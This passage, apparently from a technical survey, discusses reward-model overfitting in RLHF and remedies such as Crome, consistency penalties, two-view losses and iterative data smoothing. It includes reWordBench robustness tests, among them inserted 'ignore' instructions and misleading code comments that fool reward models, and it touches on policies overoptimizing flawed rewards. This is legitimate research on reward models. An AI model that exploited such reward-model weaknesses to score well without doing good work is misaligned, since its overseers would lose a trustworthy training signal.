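The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 for a gap of 2. Crome gives these losses the same weight throughout training. The table shows average RewardBench accuracy for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. One type reads both responses together, while the other scores each separately, as the reinforcement learning methods described earlier require.

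| Training data | Reads both responses | Scores each separately |
|---|---|---|
| Original comparisons | 81.2% | 79.1% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 83.5% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 85.5% |

Most of Crome's advantage over RRM comes from the safety questions. When the reward model scored each response separately, accuracy on these questions was 84.1% with Crome and 73.1% with RRM, but accuracy on difficult chat questions was lower with Crome (65.8%) than with RRM (69.2%). In another test, Crome and RRM each picked the best of 32 responses to each benchmark prompt. GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick 45.5% of the time and RRM's 22.0%, and judged the rest ties.

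These gains may come partly from knowledge that Gemini added. RRM only rearranges existing responses, while Crome gets new text and new quality judgments from another language model. Crome still scored 85.2% with the weaker Gemma-3-27B in place of Gemini, against 82.5% for RRM in the same comparison. So Crome doesn't depend on Gemini in particular, but Gemma-3-27B is three times the size of the reward model being trained.

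The new text would make Crome more useful than RRM for a small fresh pool, since it adds evidence about which of two suitable answers is better. It could also introduce a surface feature, because one answer in each new pair comes from the rewriting model. If most of the rewrites made answers worse, the reward model could do well by penalizing the rewriting model's style. Using similar numbers of improved and worsened answers would remove this clue.

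### What an adaptive version would need

RRM and Crome come closest to adapting when they use an ordinary reward model's mistakes to decide which extra pairs to keep. They make this selection once, before the final training, based on which pairs were hard for that model, which doesn't show whether the model had memorized its training data. Both methods also start from large fixed datasets.

Since $r_t$ does not carry over to the Bradley–Terry loss, a controller like ADA's would have to use the adapted $r_v$ or the difference between training and held-out accuracy. Both require holding out some of the fresh samples.

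The controller would also have to react much faster. Wolf and colleagues trained each reward model for five passes over 1,000 comparisons, so each model processed 5,000 in total. With ADA's step of 0.0005 for every 256 samples, $p$ would reach only 0.01 by the end of training. Even in the 748-update GAD run that Ma and colleagues measured, $p$ could not rise above 0.38. A larger step would solve this but make the controller respond more to chance, because a small held-out set gives only a rough estimate of $r_v$. Developers who retrain in rounds could instead adjust $p$ once per round and start each round from the last value.

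Since fixed alterations did about as well as ADA on faces, a first experiment on text could omit the controller. It would retrain a reward model several times on 1,000 fresh comparisons, each time stripping the formatting with a different fixed probability, and measure accuracy on held-out fresh samples. If no probability improved that accuracy, there would be no reason to build a controller for this alteration.

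## Do consistency penalties and softer labels reduce the overfitting?

A consistency penalty makes it harder for a reward model to memorize the exact wording of its training samples, and softer labels keep a single comparison from producing an extreme score. Neither stops the model from relying on a surface feature that reliably predicts the label, unless the penalty compares versions of a sample that differ in that feature. The language-model experiments described here used standard datasets, so they do not show how well either method works on a small pool of recent policy samples.

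### Equal scores for altered images

Consistency regularization adds a loss term that penalizes a network for giving different scores to two versions of the same sample. CR-GAN, a 2020 method, applied it to the discriminator's real images. If $T$ is a random alteration, such as a small shift, and $D$ is the discriminator's raw score, the extra term is

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}\big[(D(x) - D(T(x)))^2\big].$$

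Balanced consistency regularization, a later version from the same year, adds a matching term for generated images:

$$\lambda_r\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}\big[(D(x) - D(T(x)))^2\big] + \lambda_g\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[(D(G(z)) - D(T(G(z))))^2\big].$$

The constants $\lambda$ set the strength of each term. A discriminator that recognizes a photograph by its exact pixels incurs a high penalty. If it gives a training face a score of 2 and the same face, shifted by three pixels, a score of −1, the squared difference is 9. Shifts of up to eight pixels horizontally and vertically create $17 \times 17 = 289$ versions of each face, and all of them need similar scores to keep the penalty low. A large network could still memorize every version, so the penalty makes memorization harder but doesn't rule it out.

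Karras and colleagues found the balanced version highly effective on face and cat photographs when data was not too scarce. Its benefits largely added to those of adaptive augmentation. To combine the two, they altered each image with adaptive augmentation, then made a second version of the result for the penalty.

The drawback of the penalty is the leak described earlier. Once the discriminator scores centered and shifted faces alike, the generator can produce either. Rotations of up to 45 degrees leaked in the same way. Karras and colleagues concluded that the penalty is essentially a way of adding altered images to the training set, though they could not predict whether the penalty or adding the images directly would work better. The penalty worked much better for shifts, while adding the images directly worked much better for mirror images.

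The leak suggests that a consistency penalty should train a reward model to give a response and its altered version the same score only if they are equally good, because the policy may learn to write either one.

### How rewording affects reward models

Paraphrases are a natural choice, since two answers with the same meaning usually deserve similar scores. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) measured how far existing reward models fall short of this. They altered the questions and answers in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, then tested ten leading reward models. Three of these models, named here by family and number of parameters, show the range of results.

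| Alteration | Skywork, 8 billion | InternLM2, 20 billion | Skywork, 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the text | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong letters in 30% of words | 5 | 10 | 19 |
| Better answer quoted before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Paraphrase | 16 | 8 | 15 |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 23 | −1 | 19 |
| Look-alike characters from other alphabets | 32 | 35 | 20 |
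| "# bad" after each line of the better program, "# good" after each line of the worse one | 71 | 40 | 41 |

The numbers are percentage points of accuracy lost, so −1 is a small gain. Several of these alterations test whether a model relies on surface features. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, the correct answer always appears in a box and the wrong one follows an "# Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats cut the smaller Skywork model's accuracy from 95% to 73%, so it had been relying on the format. The misleading comments cut its accuracy on programs to 22%, far below chance, although they don't change what the programs do.

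Swapping in look-alike characters gives the network unfamiliar input even though a person can't see the change, so a drop in accuracy may reflect poor handling of strange text. None of the 28 alterations isolates sample memorization. Isolating it would require making the same comparison on training and held-out examples.

### A penalty on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then trained their own reward model with a consistency penalty. They used HelpSteer2, a standard collection of answers with ratings, and had the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase every answer. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ with rating $s$, and its paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, training minimizes

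$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y) - s)^2 + \alpha\,(R(x,y) - R(x,\tilde{y}))^2\big],$$

with $\alpha = 10$. For comparison, they trained another model on the paraphrases as ordinary extra data, replacing the second term with $(R(x,\tilde{y}) - s)^2$. Suppose an answer has a rating of 4 and the model scores it 4 but its paraphrase 3. The penalty costs 10 and the extra-data loss 1. If the model scores both versions 3, the penalty costs nothing, because the scores agree even though both are wrong. All the information about quality comes from the rating.

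The table gives accuracy on the original RewardBench questions, followed by accuracy after the alterations.

| Questions | Ordinary training | Paraphrases as extra data | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

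The penalty roughly halved the loss of accuracy on both kinds of chat question. A smaller loss doesn't by itself show that a reward model is better, because one that gave every answer the same score would lose nothing. Accuracy on the altered questions is a better measure. It rose by 3 to 4 points in three categories and fell by 2 in safety, though Wu and colleagues note that HelpSteer2 has no examples aimed at safety. The penalty lowered accuracy on the original questions by 2 to 6 points, but they argue that the altered questions are the better guide to quality because the original scores may partly reflect overfitting.

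On difficult chat questions, the penalty barely reduced the loss from paraphrasing, from 6.6 points to 6.4, but it reduced the average loss from the other alterations from 17.1 points to 8.9. The model had therefore learned something more general than how to recognize paraphrases, perhaps to react less sharply to any change in its input.

The penalty also improved the outputs that the reward model selected. Wu and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of 64 responses to about 3,000 prompts, and also fine-tuned a policy on the picks. The only judge was another language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which preferred the penalized model's results in up to 59% of cases. When responses were nearly equal in length, the penalized model won 58% and 57% of the time for direct selection on two sets of prompts, and 52% for the fine-tuned policy. These checks used only 100 to 250 pairs each, so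 their margins of error are 6 to 10 points, and the result for the fine-tuned policy could be chance.

### What a paraphrase penalty could do for a small pool

The experiment used ratings, but the same penalty can accompany the Bradley–Terry loss. There it would also limit the inflated scores that come from fitting every training pair. Suppose a reward model ranks a pair correctly with a gap of $g$, and paraphrasing the winner changes its score by a share $c$ of that gap. The loss on this pair is

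$$\log(1 + e^{-g}) + \alpha\,(cg)^2.$$

The best gap is now finite, and it is smaller when more of it depends on wording. With $\alpha = 10$, it is 3.5 if paraphrasing removes 2% of the gap, 1.2 if it removes 10%, and 0.1 if it removes half. A preference based on a phrase in one winning story would nearly disappear, while one based on the plot could remain.

A consistency penalty on paraphrases reduces memorization of wording more than memorization of content. The reward model could still learn that the story about a lighthouse won, since a paraphrase of that story is also about a lighthouse.

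A consistency penalty based on paraphrases does little to reduce reliance on most surface features. Wu and colleagues instructed the paraphrasing model to maintain the style of the text, so a paraphrase should normally keep its headings, tone and approximate length. If a reward model adds 3 points for headings, it adds them to both versions and incurs no penalty. To reduce reliance on headings, developers would have to pair each answer with a version that has none. That assumes headings never matter, which is wrong for some prompts. Paraphrasing can also fail when a prompt asks for exactly five words, because the paraphrase of a good answer may have a different number.

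A consistency penalty needs no labels, which is an advantage when the pool is small. Balanced consistency regularization uses this advantage by applying the penalty to a constant supply of newly generated images. Developers with 1,000 labeled comparisons could likewise paraphrase 50,000 unlabeled outputs from the latest policy and apply the penalty to all of them. This would discourage the reward model from reacting to wording across far more text than it could memorize, although the labels would still come from 1,000 comparisons. Wu and colleagues did not test this, because they paraphrased only rated answers.

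### Two answers as two views of a prompt

Lang and colleagues did use unlabeled outputs from the latest policy. Besides the system described earlier, which labels its own outputs, their Reward Learning on Policy has a version with no new labels at all. It samples two answers to the same prompt and treats them as two views of it. Small networks turn the reward model's final layer into a probability distribution over a summary $z$ of each view. Training then adds the following term to the usual loss on the original human comparisons:

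$$-I(z_1; z_2) + D_{\mathrm{SKL}}\big(p(z \mid v_1) \,\|\, p(z \mid v_2)\big).$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two views. The mutual information $I$ measures how much one summary reveals about the other, so the first term favors keeping what the two answers share. The second term, a symmetric version of the KL divergence, favors discarding whatever appears in only one answer.

The table gives win rates against a reference model. An automatic judge decided the first three rows, and people decided the last.

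| Test | Ordinary RLHF | Two views | Self-generated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 805 instructions | 46.8% | 49.1% | 50.2% |
| LLMBar, 100 instructions | 47.5% | 48.5% | 50.5% |
| Vicuna, 80 instructions | 57.5% | 61.3% | 62.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, human judges | 55.1% | 56.5% | 57.4% |

The two-view version did better than ordinary RLHF on every test, but the gains are small for test sets of this size. On LLMBar, one percentage point corresponds to a single instruction. When Lang and colleagues kept only the first term in a further experiment on AlpacaFarm, the win rate fell from 49.1% to 48.1%. Replacing the loss with one that preserved as much information as possible about each answer gave 44.4%, worse than ordinary RLHF.

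This loss seems unlikely to teach a reward model about quality. A paraphrase should be as good as the original, but a second sample from the policy may be much better or worse than the first. If one answer dates the opening of the Golden Gate Bridge to 1937 and the other to 1973, the loss trains the model to ignore the date, even though the date determines which answer is better. The two answers share features such as their topic, the policy's formatting habits and any mistake the policy makes every time. A reward model that fully minimized the loss would give both answers the same score, so GRPO would get no training signal from comparing them.

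Two parts of the design prevent this outcome. The original human comparisons still require the model to separate good answers from bad ones. The loss also acts on the summaries rather than the score, so the final layer can keep differences that the summaries omit. The most plausible benefit of the loss is adapting the network's internal features to the latest policy's text, which would address staleness. Because the fresh outputs are unlabeled, the reward model also has no new labels to memorize. But the loss does not discourage reliance on surface features, and could even strengthen those that appear in all the policy's answers.

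Self-generated labels at least indicate which answer is supposed to be better, but they are not very accurate. They agreed with AlpacaFarm's simulated annotator 59% of the time, compared with 56% when the existing reward model picked the winner of a random pair and 52% when the policy did. If the errors were independent of everything else, labels that are right with probability $p$ would multiply the strength of every real pattern by $2p-1$. At 59% this factor is 0.18, so detecting a pattern would take about 31 times as many comparisons as with perfect labels. The errors may not be independent, since the preferred answers averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449. A reward model could learn to prefer longer answers from such labels, however many there are.

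### One comparison and an infinite gap

A hard label records a comparison as a certain win, even if another judge might have chosen differently. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows the danger with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first option beats either other option with 73% probability. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons between the first and second options, but only one between the first and third.

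The 1,000 comparisons give a fitted gap close to the true value of 1. The single comparison has no opposing result to limit the gap, so its loss, $-\log \sigma(\text{gap})$, keeps falling as the gap grows, and the best fit is an infinite gap in favor of whichever option won. The third option has a 27% chance of winning. If it wins, a policy that follows the fitted rewards always chooses it, even though its true reward is 0.

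In a small fresh pool, nearly every response is like the third option. Wolf and colleagues' reward models saw each response in only one comparison. Because responses share features, what a network learns from other pairs normally limits the gap between two scores. But the more it recognizes individual responses, the closer it comes to the three-option example. If the labels are noisy, it will fit the wrong ones as confidently as the right ones.

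Stopping training early reduces the damage from overfitting. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all options start with equal scores, one step of gradient descent gives each a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. The first option would typically win about 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with the second and lose 269. Even if it also lost its single comparison with the third, its wins minus losses would be 461, against 1 for the third. The scores of rarely compared options hardly change in one step, whatever the results of their comparisons.

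This may help to explain an earlier finding by Ouyang and colleagues, cited by Zhu and colleagues, that a reward model's held-out loss can worsen after one pass over the data. That finding need not conflict with the result of Gao and colleagues that four passes left the gold reward unchanged, because held-out loss and gold reward measure different things. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly and the two scores in every pair differ by 1, which gives an average loss of 0.61. If further training widens every gap to 3 without changing the order of any pair, the loss rises to 0.95 while accuracy stays at 70%. A rising held-out loss therefore shows that the model has become overconfident, but not necessarily that it ranks responses less accurately.

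### Labels that change during training

In iterative data smoothing, the reward model gradually revises the labels it trains on. Each label $y_i$ starts at 1, meaning that the recorded winner certainly won. After each epoch, the method updates it to

$$y_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\, y_i + \beta\, \sigma\big(R(\text{winner}) - R(\text{loser})\big).$$

In the next epoch's loss, the recorded winner counts as the better response with weight $y_i$ and the loser with weight $1-y_i$. The loss is lowest when the winner's reward minus the loser's is $\log(y_i/(1-y_i))$, which is finite for any label strictly between 0 and 1.

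Zhu and colleagues set $\beta = 0.7$ for language models. If the reward model predicts a 60% chance for the recorded winner after the first epoch, the new label is $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.72$, and the reward gap that minimizes the loss is 0.94. If the prediction is only 20%, the new label is 0.44, and training slightly favors the recorded loser.

Fixed label smoothing, which might set every label to 0.95, can't reverse a label in this way. In the three-option example, it would limit the gap from the single comparison to about 2.9, but the third option would still come out ahead 27% of the time. With iterative smoothing, suppose the first epoch gives the options scores of 0.5, −0.5 and roughly 0. The model then gives the third option a 38% chance of beating the first. If the scores stay there, the mistaken label falls from 1 to 0.56 and then to 0.43, at which point it favors the first option.

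The original human labels also fade. After $t$ updates, the original label directly contributes only $0.3^t$ of the current one, which is 30%, 9% and 2.7% after the first three updates. Zhu and colleagues prove that the process can settle only where all options have equal rewards. The method works if training stops in time, because pairs with many comparisons reach sensible scores long before their labels fade. At the end of each epoch, they returned to the checkpoint with the lowest loss on a large validation set, which developers with 1,000 fresh comparisons can't easily set aside.

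In the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and relabeled a large set of chatbot comparisons with it. They drew each label at random using Bradley–Terry probabilities, so some labels disagreed with the gold model's scores. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. With ordinary training, the models began to overfit after one or two epochs, while with iterative smoothing the held-out loss kept falling until training converged. When they optimized a 125-million-parameter policy against the best checkpoint from each method, ordinary training led to overoptimization within a few thousand steps, but the gold reward kept rising with iterative smoothing. On a second dataset, which contained summaries, ordinary training caused no comparable fall in held-out accuracy, but the policies from the two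 methods still differed significantly in gold reward.

These results support using softer labels to counter memorized label noise. Whether they would help with a small fresh pool depends on how quickly the reward model memorizes it. The theory relies on some pairs having many more comparisons than others, but in a fresh pool each pair usually has one, so the method must rely on features shared across pairs. After the first epoch, the model should be confident about labels that fit the general pattern and doubtful about the rest. If it has already memorized the pool and gives every recorded winner a 99% chance, the labels fall only from 1 to 0.993, and the wrong labels stay almost unchanged.

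Softer labels do not correct a reward model's reliance on surface features. If annotators tend to prefer longer answers, the reward model learns that preference and the revised labels preserve it. Labels that go against the pattern, such as one where an annotator rightly preferred a concise answer, are among the most likely to be softened. Zhu and colleagues' analysis attributes overfitting and overoptimization to random variation in preferences, but they acknowledge that bias may also contribute.

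### Making a discriminator less certain

Two methods for image GANs have a similar aim. In adaptive pseudo augmentation, Jiang and colleagues show the discriminator some generated images labeled as real. They adjust the share of these images with the same kind of controller as adaptive discriminator augmentation. If the share is $\epsilon$, the ideal discriminator becomes

$$D(x) = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,p_{\text{data}}(x) + \epsilon\, p_G(x)}{(1-\epsilon)\,p_{\text{data}}(x) + (1+\epsilon)\,p_G(x)}.$$

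Jiang and colleagues prove that training still ideally ends with the generator matching the data and every image scoring 0.5. Before then, the discriminator can no longer be certain that an image is generated. If it had memorized all its training photographs, it would give every other image a score of $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$ instead of 0, which is 0.23 when the share $\epsilon$ is 0.3. But good and bad images would get the same score, so the generator would still get no guidance. The method must therefore work mainly by keeping the discriminator from memorizing all the photographs. Jiang and colleagues report image quality comparable to or better than that of other remedies, and further gains when they combined the method with ordinary augmentation.

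A discriminator that separates a teacher's answers from a student's could use the same trick. Some of the answers labeled as the teacher's would come from the current student. With $\tau$ for the teacher's distribution and $q$ for the student's, the ideal score becomes

$$\log\!\left((1-\epsilon)\,\frac{\tau(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + \epsilon\right) + c(x).$$

Like the original, this score rises with $\tau/q$, so the ranking of answers to a prompt does not change. In the earlier two-answer example, a share of 0.3 reduces the gap from 2.77 to 1.88, but GRPO's rescaling would again cancel the change. The trick could help by making the student's answers harder to memorize as negatives, but an ideal discriminator would still score the teacher's bold headings higher than the student's plain text. The trick doesn't suit human preference labels, because presenting a rejected answer as the preferred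 one just adds an error.

The LeCam penalty, from 2021, limits the discriminator's scores without changing the labels. It keeps running averages of the scores for real and generated images, then penalizes each image's score for moving away from the other group's average. This counteracts the tendency of the two groups' scores to drift apart during memorization. A Bradley–Terry reward model has no fixed zero point, so the closest equivalent would be a penalty on the squared difference between the two scores in each pair. Unlike the paraphrase penalty, it would limit a difference based on correct arithmetic as much as one based on a memorized phrase.
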